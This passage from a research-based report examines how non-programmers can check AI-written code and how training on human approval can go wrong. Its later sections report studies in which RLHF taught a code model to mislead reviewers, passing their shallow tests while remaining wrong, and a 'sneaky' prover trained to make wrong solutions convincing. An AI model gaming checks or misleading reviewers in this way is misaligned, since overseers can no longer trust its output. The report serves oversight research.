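6. The operator approves the change before it reaches the live platform.

The system's permissions let the agents use test data but not live data. The operator sometimes had fresh agents run wider audits to look for problems that the reviews of individual changes had missed. For difficult decisions, she asked models from several companies the same question, without showing any model the others' answers.

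After confirming a fault, she asked the agent to fix it, look for similar faults elsewhere and record any lesson worth keeping. She decided which lessons went into the rulebook. She told the researchers, "I don't trust a test just because it passes," so her workflow included recreating a fault on purpose to confirm that the test for it would fail. A non-programmer can ask for this check without being able to read the test.

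Ferris and Bonilla compared the operator's checks with four outside lists of security requirements and common weaknesses, including the US rules on protecting health data. Nobody had consulted these lists while building the checks, yet the checks covered 69 of the 84 items (82%). That is a good result for someone without training, though the AI models may have learned from the lists, which are public. An item counted as covered if a check for it existed, but some of her checks did not work.

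### Four questions to ask about any check

Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. An audit stopped running without raising an alarm. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If 90 of 100 checks returned a result and all 90 passed, such a report would show 100%. In the most serious incident, a monitor treated legitimate long-running work as a failure and kept trying to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

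Ferris and Bonilla draw four questions from these failures. The last column of the table adds a way to answer each one without reading code.

| Question | Failure behind it | What a non-programmer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the check look at the outcome that matters? | Backup monitors looked at steps in the process | Restore a backup to a spare copy and look for recent records |
| Is there evidence that it ran? | An audit stopped unnoticed | Look for the date and the number of items checked in the latest report |
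| Do missing or empty results show up? | Missing checks dropped out of the pass rate | Compare the number of results with the number of checks |
| How much damage can a wrong result do? | A monitor "repaired" healthy work | Let the check raise an alarm, but require approval for any repair |

The operator could judge a scheduling page by trying it in staging. The clearest failures were in things she could not see, such as backups and audits, where she depended on reports from other software. An AI reviewer's approval is another such report, and she can't tell what it means unless she knows what the reviewer looked at.

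This is a single case with no comparison group. The operator had helped create both the platform and the rules for overseeing it, which may have made the account too favourable. Ferris and Bonilla do not conclude that the workflow reduced defects, that the platform was secure or legally compliant, or that the workflow would work for anyone else. The records include only the failures that somebody noticed, so they cannot show how many faults got past every check.

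### How many faults AI reviewers find

In the best-known early test of AI reviewers, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to criticise code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, and both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of them than human reviewers did. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example.

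CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, more often than people did. When reviewers started from its comments and removed or edited them, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false reports. Those reviewers could read the code, but a non-programmer would need another way to tell a real bug from an invented one, such as asking for an input that makes the program fail and then running the program on that input.

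CriticGPT also reviewed answers that one person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person read the answer with the criticism, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second reviewers who worked without criticisms gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. CriticGPT thus directed people to real problems, but about three quarters of its reports did not lower the rating substantially.

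GPT-4 is now a very old model. Two studies from 2026 suggest that the results depend heavily on the kind of error.

In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) asked four models to estimate the probability that a program would pass a programming contest's tests. The researchers took correct programs and put one defect in each, such as a loop that stops one step early. They also made harmless edits, such as adding a comment. The table shows how often a model's estimate fell by more than five percentage points.

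| Model | Reacted to a defect | Reacted to a harmless edit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 8% |

These figures make the models look better than they are, for two reasons. First, they exclude programs that a model rated below 50% before the edit, although all of those programs were correct. GPT-5.2 rated 75 of the 134 original programs that low, and each of the other models did so for between 16 and 50. Second, the figures depend on comparing the estimates before and after the edit. A user who asks for a review sees only one version, so if the estimate fell from 90% to 80%, she would see only the 80%, which would not look like a warning.

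Zhang and Branson (2026), in *Neurodata Without Boredom*, tested AI reviewers on work closer to ordinary data analysis. Coding agents converted data from eight neuroscience papers into a common format. The agents had to decide, for example, which recordings to include and what each variable meant. Two human experts rated 1,236 of these decisions against reference solutions, and the first expert marked 159 as mistakes. AI reviewers then rated the same decisions, with or without the reference solutions.

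| Reviewer | Mistakes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | 60% | 5% |
| Claude, no reference | 28% | 8% |
| Codex, no reference | 56% | 22% |
| Claude, with reference | 72% | 20% |
| Codex, with reference | 86% | 31% |

Without the reference solutions, the AI reviewers did only slightly better than chance. Codex found twice as many mistakes as Claude, but it also flagged many more sound decisions. With the reference solutions, both found far more mistakes, though they often flagged superficial differences.

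Most of the mistakes were errors of method in code that ran properly. One agent divided the recordings into time intervals so long that they lost much of the detail in the brain activity. The simplified data scored better on the study's automatic test than the expert's version, so the score did not reveal the problem.

AI reviewers therefore seem most useful for coding errors, which a non-programmer can rarely find by reading an explanation. They are less reliable on method errors, and Litvak's experiment suggests that they also miss omissions. Someone who knows the subject has a better chance of catching method errors and omissions, especially if she has worked out at least one case by hand and can give it to the AI reviewer as a partial reference.

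### Debugging queries with an AI system

In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people faulty queries to repair. They assigned each person three tasks with ChatGPT and a search engine and one with only the search engine, allowing up to 20 minutes per task.

| | With ChatGPT | Search only |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 43 | 16 |
| Finished | 32 | 5 |
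| Finished and correct | 23 | 1 |

If unfinished tasks count as failures, people succeeded in 53% of attempts with ChatGPT and 6% without it. Sullivan and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory because each person did only one task without ChatGPT. Of the 32 queries people finished with ChatGPT, 9 (28%) were wrong.

GPT-5.4, the model that most participants used, did better alone. When given the full request and the faulty query, it repaired each of the four queries in at least nine of ten attempts. But of 60 participant prompts that contained or referred to a query, 33 included neither the request nor a description of the tables. Some participants held information back because they wanted a hint or an explanation instead of a solution.

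A reviewer that has not seen the request cannot tell whether a query answers it. In the study by Amin and colleagues, all four models ranked programs much better when they saw the full problem statement instead of its identifier. A user should give a reviewer her original request, her note of what a correct answer contains and a description of the tables, but she should leave the request out when asking for an explanation.

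A model can still misread a complete request. GPT-5.5 failed on one of the four queries in all ten attempts, possibly because it interpreted "consecutive months" differently from the researchers.

Eight of the 16 participants were beginners with less than a year of SQL experience. The study gives no separate success rates for them, but it describes how some of them worked. In one task, a query was supposed to find customers whose consumption had grown for at least three months in a row. One beginner asked ChatGPT whether the query was comparing each month with the first month instead of the previous one. That was the error, and it meant that the query would count consumption of 100, 150 and then 120 units as growth, because 150 and 120 are both above 100.

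Another beginner built a small made-up dataset and ran the faulty query on it, which made the error easier to see. A third preferred to use ChatGPT to help them think, saying that if it just gave a solution and called it correct, "I cannot verify it". All eight were university students who had started learning SQL, so a non-programmer would probably find it harder to spot a wrong repair.

### How several checks combine

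Suppose that a user reads the explanation, which catches 40% of errors, checks the result, which catches 50%, and asks for an AI review, which catches 60%. These rates are only for illustration. If the checks are independent, so that an error which escapes one is no more likely to escape the others, the share that escapes all three is

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12

Together the checks catch 88% of errors.

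Now suppose that 30% of errors are invisible to all three checks, perhaps because they come from a rule that nobody wrote down. Each check still catches the same share of all errors as before, but everything it catches is among the visible 70%. Its detection rate for visible errors is therefore higher: 40/70 (57%), 50/70 (71%) and 60/70 (86%). The share of visible errors that escapes all three is

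0.43 × 0.29 × 0.14 = 0.017

So the checks catch 98.3% of the visible errors, which is about 69% of all errors. In general, if a share *s* of errors is invisible to every check and check *i* catches a share *dᵢ* of all errors, together they catch

(1 − *s*) × [1 − Π(1 − *dᵢ* / (1 − *s*))]

where Π means multiplying the terms for all the checks.

Adding a fourth check that catches 50% of errors but has the same blind spot as the others would raise the total only from 69% to 70%, while adding one that catches half of the errors the others miss, including those in the blind spot, would raise it to 84%. The user should therefore look for a check that can catch errors her current ones can't, even if it is no better overall.

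Adding checks also increases false alarms. If each of the three checks independently flags 10% of correct outputs, and the user rejects anything flagged at least once, she will reject 27% of her correct outputs. If 10% of outputs were wrong at the start, 1.8% of those she accepts would be wrong if the checks were fully independent, and 4.5% with the shared blind spot. With a single check that caught 40% of errors, the figure was 6.9%.

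### Blind spots that builder and reviewer share

Models from one family are trained on much the same data by similar methods. If the builder's code doesn't account for two people sharing a name, a reviewer from the same family may well miss the error. A fresh context prevents the builder's conversation from influencing the reviewer, but it doesn't change what the model has learned. The healthcare operator's builder and routine reviewers were all Claude models, and Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that they may have shared blind spots.

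*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that when two reviewers make the same mistakes, together they miss almost as many errors as either does alone. Using a model from another company may help, but it doesn't make the reviews independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges marked wrong answers as right when they would have given the same wrong answer, and were often especially generous to models from their own provider. But in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), different kinds of AI judge from different companies also tended to make the same errors. Zhang and Branson found no evidence that having one company's model review another's work improved the results.

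*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured the effect with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions caught 43% of the errors between them, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 caught 57%. But this pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a stronger reviewer rather than from using two different models. Reviewing in a fresh session was not by itself significantly better than reviewing in the original conversation.

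Combining several reviewers can also give worse results than using the best one alone. Amin and colleagues combined their four models' rankings of real contest programs into one. The combined ranking had an AUROC of 0.87, above the models' average of 0.80 but below the best single model's 0.92.

AI reviewers can do harm if allowed to change the code. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote a program and another returned a final version without running it. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed programs by GPT-5.5, the share that passed all the tests rose from 72% to 90%. With the roles reversed, the share fell from 91% to 83%, because GPT-5.5 repaired 3 faulty programs and broke 13 working ones. A non-programmer should ask the reviewer for a list of faults, have the builder fix them one at a time, and repeat her checks after each fix.

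The checks least likely to miss the same errors as a model use evidence from outside the model, such as a total from the accounts or a small example whose answer the user worked out on paper. Neither depends on how any model interpreted the request.

### Who should approve a release

The procedure below follows from the evidence on what people and AI reviewers miss, but no study has tested it as a whole.

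1. List everything the program can read, change, send or delete. A page that shows one patient's appointments may have access to every patient's records. The permissions granted to the program are better evidence of this than the AI system's description.
2. Find every line of the table below that applies, and follow the strictest. A simple program can still have serious effects.
3. Carry out the checks, and put the four questions from the healthcare case to any automated check.
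4. Have a named person approve the release and record which version they approved. Any later change to the program needs a new decision.

| What the program does | Who can approve it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Makes a draft, a page layout or a chart for internal use | Non-programmer alone | She can see most of the faults that matter, and the others do little harm |
| Edits a copy of the data while the original stays untouched | Non-programmer alone | She can discard the copy if something is wrong |
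| Produces a figure that other people will use for a decision | Non-programmer, after a second method | A wrong figure usually looks normal, and others will assume that someone has checked it |
| Combines or filters many records | Non-programmer, after a second method | Missing records leave no trace in the result |
| Produces the same report every month | Non-programmer, after a second method | One error will recur, and people check less after a run of good results |
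| Controls logins, permissions or access from the internet | Person who reads code | The program can work perfectly for honest users and still let a stranger in |
| Stores or shares personal data | Person who reads code | Nobody can take back a leak, and it harms people who had no say in the decision |
| Makes payments, charges customers or sets wages | Person who reads code | An error can affect many payments before anyone notices, and rare cases matter to the people in them |
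| Deletes live records, sends messages or makes other changes that nobody can reverse | Person who reads code | Finding the error afterwards does not undo the damage |
| Makes backups or repairs systems automatically | Person who reads code | A faulty backup may go unnoticed until someone needs it, and a faulty repair can damage a working system |

A second method has to be able to catch errors that the first would miss, so asking the same model again does not count. If the concert promoter has read the explanation of her query, she could check the number of singers in the result against her own list, or run the query on a small example. A review by another company's model is worth adding, but it should not be the only second method, because it may make some of the same errors as the builder.

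The person who reads code is there because the most serious faults in these programs may not show up in the explanation or the result. That person will miss errors too. Kaufman and Murali's programmers accepted about half of the incorrect assertions they saw. McAleese and Trębacz write in *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* that on extremely complex tasks, even an expert with AI help may be unable to judge the answer. Reading all the code is often impossible anyway. Ferris and Bonilla cite a developer who went from changing a few hundred lines of code a week to changing between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting coding agents.

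The non-programmer should ask narrow questions. For example, which accounts can open the patient table? What happens if the payment program runs twice? Which records will this command delete, and has anyone tested restoring them from a backup? An AI reviewer's list of possible faults can show the expert where to begin.

Under this procedure, the healthcare operator would have needed someone to read the code for payroll, access control and backups, but she approved the releases herself. Ferris and Bonilla report disruption but no leak of patient data, although the records would not include a leak that nobody noticed.

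A small practice may not be able to pay for an expert each time something changes, but it can often redesign the task so that mistakes do less harm. The AI-written program could prepare a list of payments for a person to check and enter in an established payroll service. It could work on a copy of the data without names or other identifying details, or move old records to an archive instead of deleting them. The operator could then approve some of these programs after checking their results with a second method, if someone who understands the system has confirmed that they cannot reach the live data or make payments.

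## Training AI on the judgements of people who cannot read its code

If the healthcare operator approves a faulty program, the fault affects her practice. But if a developer trains a model on approvals like hers, the model may repeat the fault for all its users.

### How approval becomes a training signal

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People judge a sample of a model's outputs, for instance by accepting or rejecting each one or choosing the better of two. Having people judge every output that training needs would be too slow and expensive, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgements. The first model then produces many outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

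Training an AI on people's judgements raises their predicted approval of its output. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that this makes programs more correct only as far as people's approval depends on correctness. They add that companies also use votes from anonymous, untrained users, who may spend about a minute on each judgement, to train and advertise models.

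### When approval rises and correctness does not

Suppose that half of a model's programs are right. Reviewers accept 80% of the right programs and 30% of the wrong ones, so the approval rate is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

Now suppose that training only makes the wrong programs more convincing, so that reviewers accept 50% of them:

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

Approval has risen by ten points, but the model is no better. A developer who assumed that the reviewers were as accurate as before would conclude that 70% of the programs were now right, since 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 is also 0.65. The share of approved programs that are wrong has actually risen from 27% to 38%.

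How much harm missed errors do in training depends on whether reviewers miss them at random. If they do, every wrong program has the same 30% chance of being accepted. But reviewers may share a blind spot. Suppose three quarters of the wrong programs have visible faults, and reviewers accept 10% of these. The other quarter leave out records, and reviewers accept 90% of those. The average is still 30%, but reviewers now accept programs that leave out records more often than correct ones, perhaps because a list without zeros or blanks looks tidier.

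The table compares the two cases under a very simple kind of training. Each new version of the model writes programs in the same proportions as the programs that reviewers approved from the previous version.

| Rounds of training | Random misses: programs right | Random misses: approval | Shared misses: programs right | Shared misses: approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% | 50% | 55% |
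| 1 | 73% | 66% | 73% | 77% |
| 2 | 88% | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 80% | 55% | 84% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 80% | 28% | 87% |

When reviewers miss errors at random, nearly every program is correct after ten rounds of training, although the reviewers have not improved. When reviewers all miss the same errors, correctness peaks after two rounds and then falls, while approval keeps rising. Even if reviewers accepted programs with omissions exactly as often as correct ones, training would not remove the omissions.

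Adding reviewers helps only when they miss errors at random. With random misses, a majority of nine reviewers would accept about 10% of the wrong programs. If the misses were instead concentrated on programs that left out records, a majority would accept nearly all of those programs.

Real reviewers do share many of their misses. In Anderson's spreadsheet experiment, 58% of people found the easiest error and 2% found the hardest.

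### Programs that passed the reviewers' tests

Wen and colleagues measured the effect on real reviewers. They started with a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, and gave it problems from programming contests. Each problem came with about 34 tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed all of them.

The researchers did not have enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how reviewers worked. The reviewers relied heavily on simple tests, writing 2.4 per program on average. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This signal correlated with people's judgements almost as well as those judgements correlated with each other (0.59 versus 0.63).

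Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs written before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own tests, and earned the most for judgements that were both correct and confident.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
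| Wrong programs that reviewers accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The reviewers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not getting careless, but nine of the ten made more mistakes on them. With so few reviewers, the statistical evidence is borderline (p = 0.049).

Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a reviewer tried, but after training, wrong programs could pass all of a reviewer's tests. One passed four such tests and left its reviewer certain it was correct, although it failed nearly three quarters of the tests supplied with the problem. The wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled conditions, so reviewers depended even more on their tests.

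These reviewers could read code and still did badly. Non-programmers can't read the program, so they have to rely on trying a few simple cases from the start. Training on their judgements would likely have at least as strong an effect, but the experiment did not include any non-programmers.

### Doubts about the experiment

The paper also reports an experiment on questions about long stories, in which training raised people's acceptance of wrong answers by about 24 percentage points. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the experiment's code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward model never saw the story. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write convincing answers.

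Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one version of this experiment, using the full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was exploiting the reward model. Wen's team replied that limited information is part of realistic human supervision. Even so, the story experiment is now poor evidence about ordinary training.

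The programming experiment has milder versions of the same problem. Its code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat this training or either of the human studies, so nobody knows how much of the effect would remain without these flaws. But the reward came from two easy tests, and a wrong program that passed both earned the full reward whether or not its problem description was complete. The result is reasonable evidence that a model trained on a shallow check learns to satisfy that check, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is in commercial models.

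The critics accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in deployed products trained on user feedback, which is also the kind of feedback non-programmers give.

### Why spreadsheet detection rates may not carry over

In the spreadsheet experiments, people found about 60% of the errors, but nobody had chosen those errors for being hard to notice. The errors left in a working spreadsheet tend to be harder to notice, because its builder has already corrected the ones she saw. But she isn't rewarded for the errors that remain, so she doesn't learn to make more of them.

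Training an AI on reviewers' approval rewards the errors they accept. Those errors may become more common, while errors that reviewers reject become rarer. In the study by Wen and colleagues, the same reviewers rejected about 70% of wrong programs before the training and 52% afterwards. A detection rate therefore applies only to a particular group of reviewers and a particular model, and a developer has to measure it again after each round of training. This requires programs whose correctness has been established without relying on those reviewers.

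### Non-experts who can question the model

One response is to give reviewers help from AI. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, describe a way to test methods of scalable oversight before models outperform every expert. The design, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and called sandwiching, uses a task on which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts then judge the result. A marketing manager checking an AI system's statistics would fit this design well.

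In their first experiment, participants answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot they knew to be unreliable. They could question it however they liked.

| Task | People alone | Best result from the model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Questions on a long story, with five minutes to answer | 49% | 67% | 77% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. But each row comes from only four people, after the researchers excluded one person per task who did far better than the others without help. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which real overseers would not. On the exam questions, 19% of the group's most confident answers were still wrong.

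*Confirmation bias*, by Recchia and colleagues, reanalyses these data and offers a less encouraging explanation. On the exam questions, people were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. They may simply have answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answer to the rest. This strategy gets better results than the person or the model alone, but it doesn't require detecting the model's errors, and it will help less as models learn more of what people know. The lower accuracy after longer exchanges doesn't show that questioning the model did harm, because people presumably asked more about the harder questions.

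Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They chose these topics so that participants would know little about them, and none of the questions involved code.

In Study 1, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers. They knew that the chatbot was right most of the time. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71% after they questioned it for as long as they liked, but they would have scored 75% by copying the answers it gave when asked directly. Those who first read the model's arguments for both sides reached 73%, compared with 69% for the others. They did better than the others on the questions that the model got wrong, but their overall improvement was not significantly greater.

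In 72 conversations, people reached the right answer even though the model had answered wrongly when the researchers asked it directly. In 40 of these, they got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. In another 20, the model switched to supporting the right answer. A more consistent model would give people fewer chances to reach the right answer in these ways.

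In Study 2, people had more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers judged 48 answers by GPT-4, of which 75% were again correct, and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with the list judged correctly 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful.

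Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they too were right 73% of the time. Two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen one. Doing the research made the people who had seen an AI answer more confident in it, even when it was wrong. This happened in the second group of recruits despite a $15 bonus for each correct answer. People who saw an AI answer seem to have treated any fact that supported part of it as evidence for its conclusion.

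A developer would gain little by training a model on final verdicts like these, since they were no more accurate than the model's own answers. People would also share many of their mistakes, because they were deferring to the same model. The judgements still contained some information, since in both experiments people moved less strongly towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right.

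Code differs from these topics in ways that could help or hurt. A non-programmer can run a program and look at the result, which she can't do with a legal opinion, but some of the program's faults never show in the result. She also knows what she wanted the program to do, which a model doesn't learn just by knowing more about the world.

### Asking easier questions

Several proposals aim to use what the person does know. In APEL, students judged which result was right on a small example, without seeing any code. A model can't gain approval this way by writing a persuasive explanation, but it can still gain approval for a program with an error that every candidate shares.

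In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) describe a system that asks users questions before any code is written. Someone who wants a website might start by writing "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". The system divides the project into small topics and asks her to choose or rank options for each. She can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The system uses her answers to revise the remaining topics, then writes a requirements document for the AI system that will build the site.

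The researchers tested the system on 37 websites. The table shows what share of the intended requirements appeared in the document.

| Model | No questions | Free-form conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's headline figure, a 54% improvement for Gemini, compares structured questions with free-form conversation, which did worse than asking nothing. Compared with asking nothing, structured questions improved results by 19% for Gemini and under 4% for Claude. Another language model, which had access to the intended requirements, simulated nearly all the users. Only one real non-expert took part, on ten projects.

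Zhou and colleagues also used answers, again from simulated users, to train a smaller model. They penalised the model for every "don't care" answer, so that it would learn to ask questions that mattered to the user. With this signal alone, the document's score rose from 52.7% to 53.6%. Adding rewards based on the true requirements raised it to 55.9%.

Structured questions could prevent intent errors and some omissions, which non-programmers have trouble finding afterwards. But they don't check whether the finished program does what the document says. The penalty would also likely teach the model to stop asking about things users have never thought about, such as backups, because those users may answer "don't care".

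### Critics and debate

An AI critic such as CriticGPT points out faults for a human judge to consider, but some of the faults it reports don't exist. If a developer trained the critic on a non-programmer's approval, it could learn to produce criticisms that merely sound right. It would be safer to reward criticisms that the non-programmer can check by running the program, such as a claim that a particular input makes it fail.

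In debate, a method Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. A debater assigned the wrong answer still has a reason to mislead, so the method depends on the judge recognising when a false claim has been exposed.

A 2025 review by Recchia and colleagues reports that people judge more accurately after a debate than after listening to a single adviser who must argue for the wrong answer half the time. That is an easy standard to beat. An ordinary AI adviser gives its best answer, and people who simply trust it do fairly well. The reviewers knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any oversight method beat an ordinary AI adviser. In a 2024 study with weaker AI models as judges, debate had no consistent overall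 advantage, but it did help when the adviser was wrong.

Nobody seems to have tested debate on non-programmers judging code. It would probably help them most when the debaters can point to evidence that a non-programmer can check. If one debater says that the concert query leaves out singers and gives Chloe as an example, the promoter can look for Chloe in the result. But if the debaters disagree about whether a line of code lets strangers read customer records, she can only judge who sounds more convincing.

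Debates between AI systems can run without a human judge. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes DebateCoder, in which two models take turns writing code and writing tests meant to break each other's code. They continue until the code passes the tests. If both models misread the request in the same way, they will agree on the wrong program.

### Training for explanations that people can check

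A developer can also train a model to write solutions whose mistakes are easy to spot. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. Their method uses a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for right solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
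3. A new verifier trains on a mixture that includes these solutions, and the cycle repeats.

Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People given 45 seconds per solution also became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work, even though the training used only AI verifiers. The sneaky prover's mistakes seemed to become harder for people to spot, but that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

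For comparison, the researchers trained another prover only to get the right answer. It solved more problems, but its solutions became much harder for people to judge, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. The helpful prover's solutions stayed readable but were less accurate, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. They suggest a developer might avoid some of it by letting one model solve the problem and training another to write up the solution.

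The method needs problems with known answers, because the rewards depend on whether each solution is right. The study did not test whether the habit of writing checkable solutions carries over to problems without known answers, so developers would have to hope that it does. It did not test code either. A reader who follows every line of a solution to a school problem has checked all of the work, but an explanation of a program is separate from the code, and a clear one may still describe something the code doesn't do.

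### Replacing human judgement with automatic tests

Developers can avoid relying on reviewers who miss errors by rewarding a program only if it passes automated tests. Many now train coding models partly this way, since a computer can check far more programs than people can. Leading companies publish little about how they balance tests and human judgement, so it is hard to say how much their models depend on reviewers' approval.

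Wen and colleagues also tried rewarding their model for passing all of a problem's tests instead of the two easiest. Its programs became more correct, and reviewers' acceptance of wrong programs rose much less. The reviewers' confidence also became a better guide to whether a program was right. So training for correctness did not make these programs harder to judge, although it had done so for the mathematics solutions.

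Only the thoroughness of the tests changed. A non-programmer's check of two or three ordinary cases is much closer to the two easy tests than to the full set.

Thorough tests also need someone to decide what the program should do. Contest problems are described in enough detail that their writers can decide the right output for every input in advance. Everyday requests leave many of these decisions open. If a model writes both the program and the tests from the same request, it may make the same wrong choice in both. Human experts make wrong choices too, and a model trained to match the faulty reference answers that Jin and Zhu found would be rewarded for repeating the experts' mistakes. Tests also miss faults that nobody thought to test for.

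For the concert promoter's request, one test might supply five singers, two of them without concerts, and require five rows. Another might supply the same singers and require three. A computer can run either test, and a model trained on the second would learn to leave out Chloe and Elena, the two without concerts. The promoter can say which test is right without reading any code.
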